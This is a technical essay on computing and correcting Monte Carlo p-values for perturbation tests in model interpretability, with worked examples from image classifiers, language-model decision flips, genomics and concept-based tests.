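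Suppose a researcher tests 16 attention heads at α = 0.05, each against random sets of activations of the same size. Under the Holm correction, no head can be significant unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/16 = 1/320. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so n must be at least 319. With n = 319, if one random set matches a head, that head's p-value is 2/320 = 0.05/8, and it can be significant only if at least eight other heads have already passed.

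Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the number of draws needed depends on how many heads reach the minimum p-value. If k heads do, their p-values must be at most k × 0.003125.

| Heads at the minimum, out of 16 | Smallest n for a rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 319 |
| 2 | 159 |
| 4 | 79 |
| 8 | 39 |
| 16 | 19 |

If eight heads have the minimum p-value, 39 draws are enough, because 1/40 = 0.025 = 8 × 0.003125. But 39 is a poor choice, because if one of the eight has a single match, the other seven have p-values of 0.025 against a threshold of 0.0219, and the researcher can reject none of them. Suppose all eight heads are truly unusual, each with a tail probability of 0.01. With 39 independent draws for each head, the chance that none of them has a match is only about 4%. With 999 draws, each would have about ten matches and a p-value near 0.011, and the researcher would almost certainly reject all eight.

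The researcher also doesn't know beforehand how many heads will have small p-values. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, point out that n usually has to allow for the worst case, in which only one p-value is small and the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is as strict as Bonferroni's. Each of the m tests then needs about m/α draws, for a total of about m²/α. That is about 5,100 draws for 16 heads, 20 million for one patch in each of 1,000 photographs, and 18 billion for the 30,000-gene study.

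### Stopping early

Much of this computation goes into targets that clearly aren't special. Besag and Clifford proposed in 1991 that the researcher choose a number h, such as 10, and stop as soon as h random perturbations have matched the target. There is also a maximum number of draws, n, in case that never happens. If the hth match comes on draw m, the p-value is

p = h/m.

If the researcher reaches n draws with fewer than h matches, the p-value is (r+1)/(n+1) as usual. With h = 10 and n = 999, if a target's tenth match comes on draw 40, its p-value is 10/40 = 0.25 and the researcher skips the remaining 959 runs.

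The formula h/m follows from the argument about ranks. Needing at least m draws to get h matches is the same as having at most h − 1 matches after m − 1 draws. Under the null hypothesis, all m possible counts from 0 to m − 1 are equally likely, so the probability is h/m and needs no further correction.

The same formula gives the average saving. Under the null hypothesis, and with h = 10 and n = 999, the expected number of draws is

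10 + 10 × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/999) ≈ 56.

If 1,000 suspicious patches are no better than random squares, testing them all takes about 56,000 random squares instead of 999,000. A patch that almost no random square matches still takes nearly all 999 draws. The rule therefore saves the most draws when most of the patches tested are no better than random squares.

The method assumes exchangeability, as the ordinary test does, and the researcher must also fix h and n in advance. Fischer and Ramdas stress that the p-value is valid only at the stopping point the rule specifies. The ordinary add-one p-value is not valid if the researcher looks at it and then decides whether to continue. Suppose someone draws 19 random squares, rejects if there is no match, and otherwise draws 20 more and tests again. This procedure rejects 6.2% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%, and more looks would raise the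 rate further.

To stop early for a strong target as well, the researcher can calculate the p-value that would result if every further draw were a match. After m draws with r matches, where r is less than h, this is

p = h/(m + h − r).

Fischer and colleagues show that this version is valid no matter when the researcher stops. With h = 10, a target with no matches in 190 draws has p = 10/200 = 0.05, so the researcher can reject then. Under a fixed plan of 999 draws, the researcher could not be certain of rejecting before draw 950. The formula is a simple case of a more general method based on betting.

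Davidson and MacKinnon aim instead to reach the decision that unlimited draws would give. They start with 99 draws and test, at a strict level such as 0.001, whether the count is consistent with a tail probability of α. If it is, they increase the number of draws to 199, then 399, and so on up to a maximum such as 12,799. Most of the computation therefore goes to targets near the threshold, where the decision is hardest.

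### Fitting the tail

Besag and Clifford's rule doesn't help a researcher who needs to estimate a p-value as small as 0.00001 but can run only 1,000 draws. *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values* (Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues, 2009) proposed fitting a smooth curve, the *generalized Pareto distribution*, to the largest random effects. The p-value is then read from the curve, even for an effect larger than any of the random ones. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the tail beyond a high enough threshold has approximately this shape.

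If k of the n random statistics exceed a threshold c, and the target's statistic exceeds it by y, the estimated p-value is

p = (k/n) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how spread out the tail is, and the shape ξ describes how quickly it thins out. When ξ = 0, the second factor becomes exp(−y/σ). In *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016) leave p-values well above α unchanged. For the others, they start with c at the 75th percentile of the random statistics, fit the curve, test the fit, and raise c until the fit is good. If no value of c gives a good fit, they keep the original p-value.

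The result can depend heavily on ξ. Suppose 100 of 999 random squares lower the probability of "dog" by more than 0.20, the fitted σ is 0.03, and the target lowers it by 0.45, so y = 0.25. With ξ = 0, the p-value is about 0.00002. With ξ = 0.1 it is about 0.0002, and with ξ = −0.1 it is about 0.000000002. A fit to 100 exceedances typically has a standard error of about 0.1 for ξ, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these three p-values is most accurate.

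A negative ξ also implies that no effect can exceed a certain limit. In the example, ξ = −0.15 puts the limit at 0.20 above the threshold. The target is beyond this limit, so it gets a p-value of exactly zero, which the add-one formula was meant to prevent. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring the fitted limit to be some distance beyond the target. Its p-values are never zero, but for an extreme target they depend partly on that distance, which it sets with a formula tuned in simulations.

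Tail fitting therefore replaces the exact guarantee with an approximation. It assumes that the random perturbations are independent draws, that the statistic varies continuously, and that the threshold is high enough for the theory to apply. It makes no sense for a label that either changes or doesn't, or for a pool of 12 attention heads, which has no tail beyond the heads themselves. Winkler and colleagues found accurate error rates in their simulations and recommend the method for most brain-imaging tests, but they also found a higher resampling risk than with some alternatives. *eQTLMAPT*, a program for genetic analysis, produced p-values as small as 10⁻⁸ from 1,000 shuffles by extrapolating from the fitted curve, but being able to produce such small values doesn't show that they are accurate.

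Duffy's *Estimating extremely small Monte Carlo P-values cheaply* extrapolates more cautiously, using only the 10 or 20 largest random statistics. In a genetic example where the theoretical p-value was 0.0002, the average estimate from 200 draws was 0.0014, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. With 10,000 draws, the average was 0.0003. The estimates were too large on average, which is the safer direction, but individual estimates could still be too small.

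### Why a z-score can mislead

Researchers often summarize the comparison with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the target perturbation's effect exceeds the average random effect. Converting the z-score to a p-value assumes that the random effects are normally distributed. In practice, they may be skewed, with most random perturbations doing almost nothing and a few doing great damage because they change something the model relies on.

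Suppose 95 of 99 random squares lower the probability of "dog" by 0.02 and the other four by 0.60. The mean drop is 0.043 and the standard deviation is 0.115. The table shows three possible targets, each lowering the probability more than the same 95 squares do.

| Fall caused by the target | z-score | p-value from the normal distribution | Add-one p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
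| 0.31 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.59 | 4.8 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

The four large effects inflate the standard deviation, which makes the first target look ordinary. The third target looks like a one-in-a-million event, although about 4% of random squares do more damage. If we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, a z-score of 4.8 implies only that the tail probability is at most 1/(1 + 4.8²), or about 0.04.

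Abrams and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on their statistic for clusters of disease. They fitted several curves to 999 simulated values and compared the curves with 100 million simulated values. The normal, lognormal and gamma curves all gave p-values that were too small. The Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many values, worked well because their statistic is a maximum over many possible clusters.

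A z-score still describes the size of an effect reasonably well when the random effects are roughly symmetric. Otherwise, the median and 95th percentile of the random effects are more informative.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

If the researcher chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the result, a test at 0.05 has a false alarm rate of 10%, because it rejects when the target is among the five largest or the five smallest of the 100 values.

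MacKinnon describes two kinds of two-sided test. The symmetric test ranks absolute values, and it suits statistics whose distribution is centred on zero. The equal-tail test does a one-sided test in each direction and doubles the smaller p-value. In add-one form this is

p = 2 × min(r₊ + 1, r₋ + 1)/(n + 1),

where r₊ counts the random statistics at least as large as the target's and r₋ counts those at least as small. Any result above 1 becomes 1.

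The two tests can give very different p-values because hiding part of a photograph usually lowers the probability of the correct label. Suppose the probability of "dog" starts at 0.5, most random squares lower it by 0.05 to 0.15, and the target raises it by 0.02. If only one of 99 random squares raises it by at least that much, the equal-tail p-value is 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. The symmetric test's p-value is close to 1 because nearly all the random squares cause a larger absolute change than the target does.

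Doubling the p-value also doubles its smallest possible value, to 2/(n+1). A single test at 0.05 then needs at least 39 draws, and 16 tests under Holm need at least 639. The equal-tail p-value for the snout patch is 0.06, so the patch's effect is significant at 0.05 only if the researcher predicted in advance that hiding the snout would lower the probability of "dog" and therefore used a one-sided test.

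### What more draws cannot buy

Davidson and MacKinnon separate the randomness in a result into two independent parts, one from the data and one from the simulated draws. Increasing n reduces only the part from the draws. A thousand random squares on one photograph, run through one trained classifier, give a precise result for that photograph and classifier, but they give no information about other photographs of dogs or about a second classifier trained from a different random starting point.

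To learn whether a result holds for other photographs, the researcher has to test more of them, but a few random squares on each are often enough. Suppose the researcher samples 50 dog photographs at random and, in each, compares the effect of hiding the snout with the effect of hiding one random square. If hiding the snout had no more effect than hiding a random square across the collection, the snout would have the larger effect about half the time. The probability that it would have the larger effect in 40 or more of the 50 photographs would be about 0.00001. This test takes 150 runs of the classifier, fewer than testing one photograph with 199 random squares, and it supports a conclusion about the whole collection.

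The researcher can also average the effect of hiding the snout over the 50 photographs, rather than calculate a separate p-value for each one. For each of n rounds, they draw one random square in every photograph and average the effects of hiding those squares. They then rank the snout's average among the n random averages and use the add-one formula to get a single p-value.

Averaging is better at finding a small effect that occurs in every photograph. Suppose that in each photograph the random squares cause falls with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that hiding the snout always causes a fall of 0.10. If the falls are roughly normal, the snout has a p-value of about 0.3 in a typical photograph, and 50 such results look unimpressive. But the standard deviation of an average over 50 photographs is 0.10/√50, or 0.014. The snout's average is 3.5 standard deviations above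 the mean and will probably exceed all 99 random averages.

Separate p-values are better when the effect is large in a few photographs and absent from the rest. If hiding the snout lowers the probability by 0.20 in ten photographs and not at all in the other 40, the average fall is 0.04. That is below the random average of 0.05, so the combined test is not significant, although some of the ten could be significant on their own. With 50 tests, however, the Holm correction requires at least 999 draws per photograph. A small p-value for the average doesn't mean the effect is present in most photographs, since a few large falls can produce it.

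The calculation changes when the same random perturbation applies to every input, as it does for directions and attention heads. A random direction that damages the model's output on one sentence probably damages it on others too, so averaging over sentences doesn't narrow the spread of the random effects as much. The 50 sentences also don't provide 50 independent tests of the target direction. If each direction had the same effect on every sentence, all 50 p-values would be identical, and under the null hypothesis there would be a 5% chance that all of them were significant. Combining them as if they were independent would then turn a false positive into overwhelming evidence. Averaging the effects over sentences gives one p-value for the direction, which still can't be smaller than 1/(n+1), where n is the number of random directions.

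Extending the test to other training runs takes the most work. A head or direction in one trained model usually has no counterpart at the same position in another, so the researcher has to train new copies and search for the target again in each before testing it. A researcher who can run a model 10,000 times would usually learn more from 99 random perturbations for each of 20 inputs in each of five trained copies than from 9,999 perturbations for one input in one copy.

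## Tests that alter the input

The patch test compares one region of a photograph with other regions. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) compares a region's original content with other content that could fill it. Burns and colleagues designed the IRT because they see an explanation of a prediction as a set of hypothesis tests. An explanation that lists ten important regions contains ten claims, and they wanted to limit the proportion of false claims. In their example, an oncologist uses a model that recommends treatment from a tumour's genes. The activity levels of different genes are highly correlated, so an explanation may name a cancer-driving gene that the model does not use.

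### Refilling a region

The test needs a *conditional model*, a second model that fills in a missing part of an input given the rest. For photographs, this is an *inpainting* model, which fills a hole so that it blends in with its surroundings. The researcher tests several regions of the dog photograph as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the untouched photograph and record the statistic t, such as the logit for "dog".
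2. Choose the regions to test, say the snout, an ear, a paw and a patch of grass.
3. Fill in the first region K times with the conditional model, leaving the rest of the photograph alone, and run the classifier on each result.
4. Count r, the number of refilled photographs whose statistic is at least t, and compute p = (r+1)/(K+1).
5. Do the same for the other regions and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all the p-values.

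With K = 99, testing four regions takes 397 runs of the classifier. If the p-values are 0.01 for the snout, 0.03 for the ear, 0.20 for the paw and 0.55 for the grass, the correction at a level of 0.2 rejects the null hypothesis for the snout and the ear.

The null hypothesis for a region is that the statistic is no more likely to exceed any given value for the original photograph than for a refilled one. Burns and colleagues test the boundary case, in which the statistic has the same distribution for both, so the p-value is conservative in the other cases. With K fills, the smallest attainable p-value for a region is 1/(K+1). Adding one more fill for that region requires one more run of the classifier and lowers this minimum to 1/(K+2).

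### One fill per region

Large inpainting and language models are too slow to fill in every region thousands of times. Burns and colleagues therefore also propose the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), which fills in each region once and records the difference z between the original statistic and the new one. If the original content is no different from a fill, either could have given the larger statistic, so z is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences then indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The researcher finds the smallest cut-off c for which

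(1 + number of regions with z ≤ −c) / (number of regions with z ≥ c) ≤ α

and rejects the null hypothesis for every region with z ≥ c.

With 60 regions and α = 0.2, if 30 regions have z ≥ 1 and seven have z ≤ −1, the ratio is (1 + 7)/30, or 0.27, which is too high. If 24 have z ≥ 2 and three have z ≤ −2, the ratio is (1 + 3)/24, or 0.17, and the researcher can report those 24. Without the added one, a researcher who saw no negative differences would estimate that there were no false discoveries. The added one also gives the ratio a minimum, as it does for the add-one p-value. At α = 0.2, the test can't reject anything unless at least five regions pass together, so it can't be used to test the snout alone. An extra run of the classifier lets the researcher test another region, but doesn't make the results for regions already tested more precise.

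The guarantee requires the differences to be independent, but differences for patches of the same photograph are not. When up to N regions are tested from each of several independent photographs, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most Nα.

The comparison of the two tests used simulated data in which the important features were known. Features came from a normal distribution centred on 4 in 30% of cases and otherwise from an uninteresting distribution, which was also the source of the fills. One model was a neural network with 25 features. The other had 100 features in 50 pairs, and a pair counted only if both features had a magnitude of at least 3. The table gives the one-sided results at α = 0.2, with 100 fills per feature for the IRT.

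| Features | Model | IRT, false discovery rate | IRT, power | OSFT, false discovery rate | OSFT, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pairs | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Correlated | Pairs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |

Surprisingly, the OSFT has twice the power of the more thorough IRT in the first row, probably because of the number of fills. With 100 fills the smallest p-value is 1/101, and with 100 features at α = 0.2 the IRT can't reject anything after the correction unless at least five features reach that minimum. The design of the simulation implies that about eight features matter in a typical input and about five of them reach the minimum, so many inputs would have slightly too few. With 499 fills, one feature at the minimum would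 be enough. The OSFT also needs at least five features to pass together, but it still needs only five if the researcher pools the features of many inputs. The IRT would then need about 5% of all the pooled features to reach the minimum. The OSFT's power of 0.836 is about as high as it could be, because 16% of the features that count as important happen to be below 3 and don't affect the output.

### Patches and film reviews

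Burns and colleagues applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 photographs from ImageNet. At α = 0.2, the test selected 72 of 222 patches that they had drawn by hand and 50 of 169 that they had generated automatically, partly with an object detector. In a photograph of two impalas, the test selected the one on the right, while LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model around the input, selected the one on the left. The two explanations look equally plausible by eye, but painting over the right-hand impala sharply lowered the probability of "impala", while painting over the other hardly changed it.

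The error guarantee for these results is weaker than α = 0.2 suggests. The 222 patches came from 50 pictures, so at least one picture had five or more. For that picture, the proven bound Nα is at least 1, which rules out no error rate. In the simulations, the error rate stayed near or below 0.2, which is somewhat reassuring. The selection was also somewhat unstable. When Burns and colleagues moved the automatic boxes by one pixel in each direction and repeated the test, on average 75% of the boxes selected in either of two runs were selected in both. If the two runs selected equal numbers of boxes, about one in seven selected boxes changed between them.

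For text, they trained one copy of the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and another to fill in missing words. They tested 95,518 words and word fragments from 1,000 reviews at α = 0.15, looking for effects in either direction. Testing both directions takes two fills per word, because the test uses one refilled output as a reference and compares how far the original output and the other refilled output are from it. The test selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible", "pleased", "disappointed" and "wonderful". For the IRT to select the same share, its p-values would have to be as low as 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006. That takes at least 166 fills per word, or about 16 million runs of the classifier instead of 190,000.

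### When the fill-in model is wrong

Both tests are valid only if the original content of an unimportant region is exchangeable with the conditional model's fill. Burns and colleagues show a failure in a photograph of an airship, to which the classifier gave a 0.970 probability of "airship". Painting over the airship lowered this to 0.052, as it should. Painting over an arbitrary piece of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the OSFT selected the sky as important too, because the inpainting model had produced an unrealistic fill.

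More fills from the same model wouldn't help. If all K fills have a visible flaw that lowers the classifier's output, the output is higher for the original sky than for any fill. The p-value is then 1/(K+1), so the false result looks stronger as K grows. The OSFT has a worse problem because it uses the negative differences to estimate the number of false discoveries. If the fills are so flawed that they always lower the output, there are no negative differences and the estimate is at its lowest.

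Even a slight flaw in the fills can cause too many false rejections. Suppose that different contents of an irrelevant region move the logit for "dog" with a standard deviation of 1, and that faint seams in the fills lower it by 0.5 on average. With unlimited fills and normal distributions, a test at 0.05 then rejects 13% of true null hypotheses. A test at 0.001 rejects 0.5% of them, five times the intended rate. If the seams lower the logit by 1, the two rates rise to 26% and 1.8%. The relative error grows as the level falls, which is a problem for corrections that rely on very small p-values.

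A conditional model can also fill the region too well. Given the rest of the dog, it may produce another convincing snout, and the classifier's output will then hardly change, however much it relies on snouts. If the fills follow the true conditional distribution for that region, the original is just another draw from it, so over many photographs the test would reject at rate α, no more often than by chance. Burns and colleagues avoid this by requiring fills that are plausible but *uninformative*, like the background that most inpainting models produce. In their simulation, the fills came only from the uninteresting distribution. There is no general method for ensuring this with real data, but researchers can at least inspect the fills, as Burns and colleagues did with the sky. Burns and colleagues also suggest using a separate model to discard unrealistic fills.

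Medical imaging also needs plausible fills. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for models that analyse tissue slides, advises researchers to blur or inpaint regions instead of setting them to zero, and to try several mask sizes. *IBO* (2024) uses inpainting to replace the parts of a tumour that an explanation ranks highest with other tissue, then checks whether the classifier's probability of "tumour" shifts, using 100 randomly chosen image patches. This comparison gives an effect size. To get a p-value, the researcher would also have to inpaint randomly chosen regions of the same size.

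### Swapped names and a win rate

Language researchers more often compare a chosen edit with random ones, as in the patch test. *ICE* (2026) presents a method for checking explanations of language models. It starts from a *rationale*, the set of words that an explanation picks out as important. The researcher keeps those words, deletes or replaces the others, and scores the model's output, then does the same for n random sets of words of equal size. *ICE* gives the add-one p-value but mainly reports the *win rate*, the share of random sets that the rationale beats. Since r counts the random sets that match or beat the rationale, the win rate is 1 − r/n.

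Its worked example is the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" with the rationale "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the researcher deletes the other words, the win rate is 92% and the verdict is "faithful". But r/n is then 0.08, so the add-one p-value is above 0.08 for any n and the result isn't significant at 0.05. The win rate could hardly be higher, because if each word counts as one unit, there are only ten possible pairs, and one draw in ten on average is the rationale itself. When the researcher replaces the other words instead of deleting them, the rationale's win rate falls to 68%.

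Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, adapt this method to test whether language models base decisions on details that shouldn't matter. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice, and changed one detail in each. For example, an edit might change a name from James Smith to Jamal Washington, attribute a study to a community college instead of Harvard, or restate a 95% survival rate as a 5% death rate. They recorded how often each of 11 models reversed its decision, which they call the flip rate.

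Each case includes 20 control edits, which replace text in the same place with random words of equal length, to check that a reversal comes from the particular swap. A case counts as a win if the outcome of the targeted swap (1 for a reversal, 0 for none) is greater than the average outcome of its 20 controls. A win rate above 55% is taken as confirmation that the swap matters more than random edits.

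This win rate can't be converted into an add-one p-value. If the swap reverses the decision, the case is a win unless all 20 controls reverse it too. A case in which the swap and 19 of the 20 controls reverse the decision is therefore a win, although its add-one p-value is 20/21, or 0.95. If the swap doesn't reverse the decision, the case isn't a win, because the controls' average can't be below zero, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. The highest flip rate for any field and type of swap, pooled over the 11 models, is 22.6%, so no pooled result can reach the 55% threshold. The threshold would make more sense if ties counted as half a win. A flip rate of 22.6% with controls that never reversed a decision would then give a win rate of 61%.

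An add-one p-value for a single case would also be of little use here. With 20 controls, its minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, which occurs only if the swap reverses the decision and none of the random edits does. No single case could remain significant after correction for 3,000 tests. Adding one control requires another call to the model and lowers the minimum to 1/22.

Combining cases works much better and requires no further calls. If the targeted swap is exchangeable with the 20 controls in every case, the researcher can pick one of the 21 edits at random in each case, treat it as the target, and count the reversals across cases. Repeating this 9,999 times gives a reference distribution for the total number of reversals. For example, if the targeted swaps reverse 12 decisions in 100 cases and the controls reverse 5% of decisions (100 of 2,000), the expected total is 112/21, or about 5.3, and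 the p-value is below 0.01.

Basu and Chakraborty's stronger evidence comes from a separate binomial test, which compares flip rates with a noise level of about 5%, estimated from 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. In finance, changing the source reversed 22.6% of decisions (95% interval 15.7% to 31.5%) and rephrasing reversed 20.4%, both far above the noise. Averaged over the ten fields, the rates were 5.8% for sources, 5.0% for phrasing and 2.2% for names and other personal details. The first two are about equal to the noise level, and the third is less than half of it. The averages therefore show that some swaps reverse more decisions than others, but not that the typical swap does more than a change of punctuation. Even in finance, the test can't determine whether a reversal is a mistake. In one case the model changed its advice from "buy" to "hold" when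 the source changed from a leading bank's analyst to a private investor's blog, and some investors would call that sensible.

### Mutations, motifs and tissue slides

In biology, an input is often a stretch of DNA and the natural edit is a mutation. *Mutation hotspots at CTCF binding sites coupled to chromosomal instability* compares mutations that recur in cancers with 10,000 mutations sampled at random from elsewhere. It uses DeepBind, a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds a given sequence, for 472 proteins that regulate genes. A mutation counts as destroying a binding site if the original sequence scores higher than 99.9% of the random mutations and the mutation lowers the score more than 99.9% of them do.

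For the change in score, that rule allows r to be at most 10, so the add-one p-value is at most 11/10,001, or 0.0011. Over 472 proteins, an unremarkable mutation would still pass this part of the test about 0.5 times on average. Requiring a high original score removes some of those false alarms, but the two conditions overlap because scores can fall furthest in sequences with a strong binding site. Bonferroni's correction would be stricter, and for 472 proteins it requires at least 9,439 random mutations. The 10,000 are just enough, provided that none of them changes the score as much as the target mutation does.

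Because the random mutations are in other sequences, a small p-value may reflect the surrounding sequence as much as the mutation. Comparing the mutation with other substitutions in the same sequence would separate the two effects. In the study, DeepBind's input is the mutated letter and the 40 letters on either side. These 81 letters allow 243 single-letter substitutions, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/243, or about 0.004.

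In *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, the researchers replaced every copy of a *motif*, a short pattern that proteins recognize, with random letters, ran their model on the altered sequence, and repeated this five times. They averaged the five predictions to limit the influence of any single replacement on the estimated effect. Five draws are useful for averaging, but a test that ranked the original against them could not give a p-value below 1/6.

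A large number of draws can mislead when they come from a small pool. *Trimodal, uncertainty-guided whole-slide framework for genome-scale spatial expression and image-only virtual perturbation* predicts gene activity from images of tumour slides and measures how the predictions respond to simulated changes. To judge whether one gene's response is unusual, it selects the 250 genes most similar to it in how widely they are active and in the mean and variance of their predicted activity. It then makes 5,000 draws with replacement from these 250 genes and reports the share of draws with a response at least as large as the gene's own.

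The null hypothesis is about genes under one simulated change, so a small p-value would not show that the change itself was special. If each draw is one gene, repeated draws add no new comparisons, as with the 12 attention heads, so the smallest attainable p-value depends on the number of matched genes, not on the number of draws as the study states. A gene that is no different from its 250 matches has a 1/251 chance of ranking above all of them, and its reported p-value is then zero. Comparing it once with each of the 250 would take a twentieth of the work and give the correct minimum, 0.004.

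*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) avoids p-values of zero by using the add-one formula with 999 draws, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.001. It measures how well a model's explanations agree with a known network of which genes regulate which, and repeats the measurement with 999 rewired networks in which every gene keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links. The test randomizes only the network, not the input or the model. A small p-value therefore means that the explanations match the real links better than would be expected from the number of links per gene alone.

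### Masking a feature in every test case

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) works mainly with tables of data and draws no random perturbations. Each row of a table is a case, such as a borrower, and each column is a feature, such as age. The method scores the model's prediction for every case in a test set twice, once with the feature's real value and once with a stand-in, such as the feature's average. The difference between the two scores is positive if the real value improves the prediction.

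The null hypothesis is that the median difference is zero or less. If it is exactly zero, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the number of positive differences in N cases has the same distribution as the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. With nine positive differences in ten cases, the probability of nine or more is 0.011 and the probability of ten is 0.001. Giesecke and colleagues report both numbers as an interval for the p-value. If α falls between them, a random number determines whether the null hypothesis is rejected, much like the random tie-breaking that Hemerik and Goeman describe.

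Each additional evaluation adds a case and halves the smallest attainable p-value. With ten cases, the p-value can be as low as 1/1,024, which would take 1,023 random perturbations under the add-one formula. This gain comes from sampling new cases, so the cases must be independent. For mortgages that lenders observe every month, Giesecke and colleagues average the differences for each loan and treat the loan as one case.

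In a simulation with 12 features that mattered and seven that didn't, the test at the 0.05 level found all 12 in each of ten experiments with only 500 cases. It was weaker when the model predicted a yes-or-no outcome, missing one of the 12 in every experiment and another in seven of the ten, even with 1,000 cases.

A variable with a very small effect can still have a very small p-value. Giesecke and colleagues tested a model that predicts which of 7,500 credit-card customers in Taiwan will fail to pay. The customer's latest repayment record had a median effect of 0.150. Age had a median effect of 0.0004, almost 400 times smaller, but its p-value was about 0.000000002. That p-value corresponds to an improvement for roughly 53% of customers, which is a weak dependence on age but very unlikely to occur by chance in a sample of 7,500.

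A large p-value doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature either. The amount of the latest payment had a median effect of −0.012 and a p-value of 1, but the model uses it, since replacing it with the average changes the score far more than replacing age does. For most customers the change is an improvement. The feature may still help a lot with a minority, such as the customers who go on to default, but a test of the median can't detect that.

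The test also has no control for the damage that altering the input does. If a researcher blanked out the snout in 50 photographs and the probability of "dog" fell in all of them, the p-value would be 1/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Blanking out a patch of grass might well give the same p-value. Replacing a column in a table with its average usually does less damage than covering part of a photograph with a black square, but it can still produce combinations of values that were not in the training data.

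### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests the importance of concepts such as "stripes" or "tail" instead of pixels. It uses vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and phrases into equal-length lists of numbers. Comparing an image's list with the list for "tail" measures how much "tail" is in the image. The researcher can then test three null hypotheses.

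- Over a whole population of images, the model's output is independent of the amount of the concept.
- The output is independent of that amount once the amounts of all the other concepts are known.
- For one particular image, with some concepts fixed at their observed amounts, fixing this one as well makes no difference to the distribution of the output.

The second null hypothesis is harder to reject than the first. For example, "stick" may be associated with the prediction "dog" across many photographs but add nothing to the prediction once the classifier has "tail" and "paws".

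The test is a game in which the researcher starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. To test the second hypothesis, each round takes one image and makes a counterfeit record of it, in which a random draw replaces the amount of the concept. The draw takes account of the image's other concepts. A function fitted to earlier rounds gives the real and the counterfeit record a score each, and the payoff is positive if the real one scores higher. If the null hypothesis is true, the two records are exchangeable, so the payoff is zero on average. The money after round t is

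Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ),

where vₜ is the fraction staked and κₜ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. In a fair game the average holding stays at 1, so the researcher can't reach 20 with a probability above 1/20.

Each extra evaluation allows another bet. The researcher can stop after any round and needn't fix the number of rounds beforehand. The early-stopping rule of Fischer and colleagues is a simple case of the same idea. If the researcher stakes half the money each round and the payoff is always 0.2, the money grows by 10% per round and passes 20 in round 32. With a payoff of 1, it passes 20 in round 8. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how soon they lead to rejection, treating earlier rejection as a sign of greater importance. They note that they have no guarantees for the rejection times,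 which also depend on how well the researcher bets.

They tried the tests on eight models. For the ten kinds of animal that the models classified best in photographs, they compared each kind's ten highest-ranked concepts with people's lists of its attributes.

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the first test scored 0.65 and the second 0.57, compared with 0.53 for an older method that fits a linear model to the concepts. On photographs of birds, the test for single images scored 0.93, but this score is inflated because the test was given the same human annotations of each bird that were later used to evaluate its results.

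The guarantee again requires the fills in the counterfeit records to follow the true distribution of the tested concept given the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam estimate this distribution from the data, which takes fairly little computation because they test at most about 20 concepts, whereas a photograph has 100,000 pixels or more.

Testing a single image can give a different answer from testing a whole collection. For the class "English springer", a breed of dog, the concept "fishing" may not matter across the collection, but it did matter for one photograph of a dog in water.

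## Tests that alter the inside of a model

A researcher can test a direction in the activations, a set of neurons, a circuit or the whole network, and each requires its own kind of random control. Researchers tested directions first. Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced *concept activation vectors* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a direction for "stripes", they trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. They then measured the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along that direction would raise the output for "zebra".

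A classifier trained to separate two arbitrary groups of pictures also yields a direction, and that direction may score high by chance. The remedy was to train the classifier many times with different random pictures, train other classifiers on random pictures alone, and compare the two sets of scores with a t-test.

A t-test compares averages, which makes it easier to pass than a test based on ranks. Suppose the scores of random directions average 0.50, those of "stripes" directions average 0.55, and both have a standard deviation of 0.20. With 20 directions of each kind, the p-value is about 0.4. With 500 of each kind, it is about 0.0001, even though about 40% of random directions score higher than a typical "stripes" direction. Training more classifiers can make the t-test's p-value arbitrarily small, while the add-one p-value of a single typical "stripes" direction settles near 0.4.

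### One direction against 500

*Refit the Probe* uses the add-one formula to test directions in small models trained on simple tasks. In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and decides at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it gives the current nesting depth. The main models have four layers with 128 activations each. They include transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

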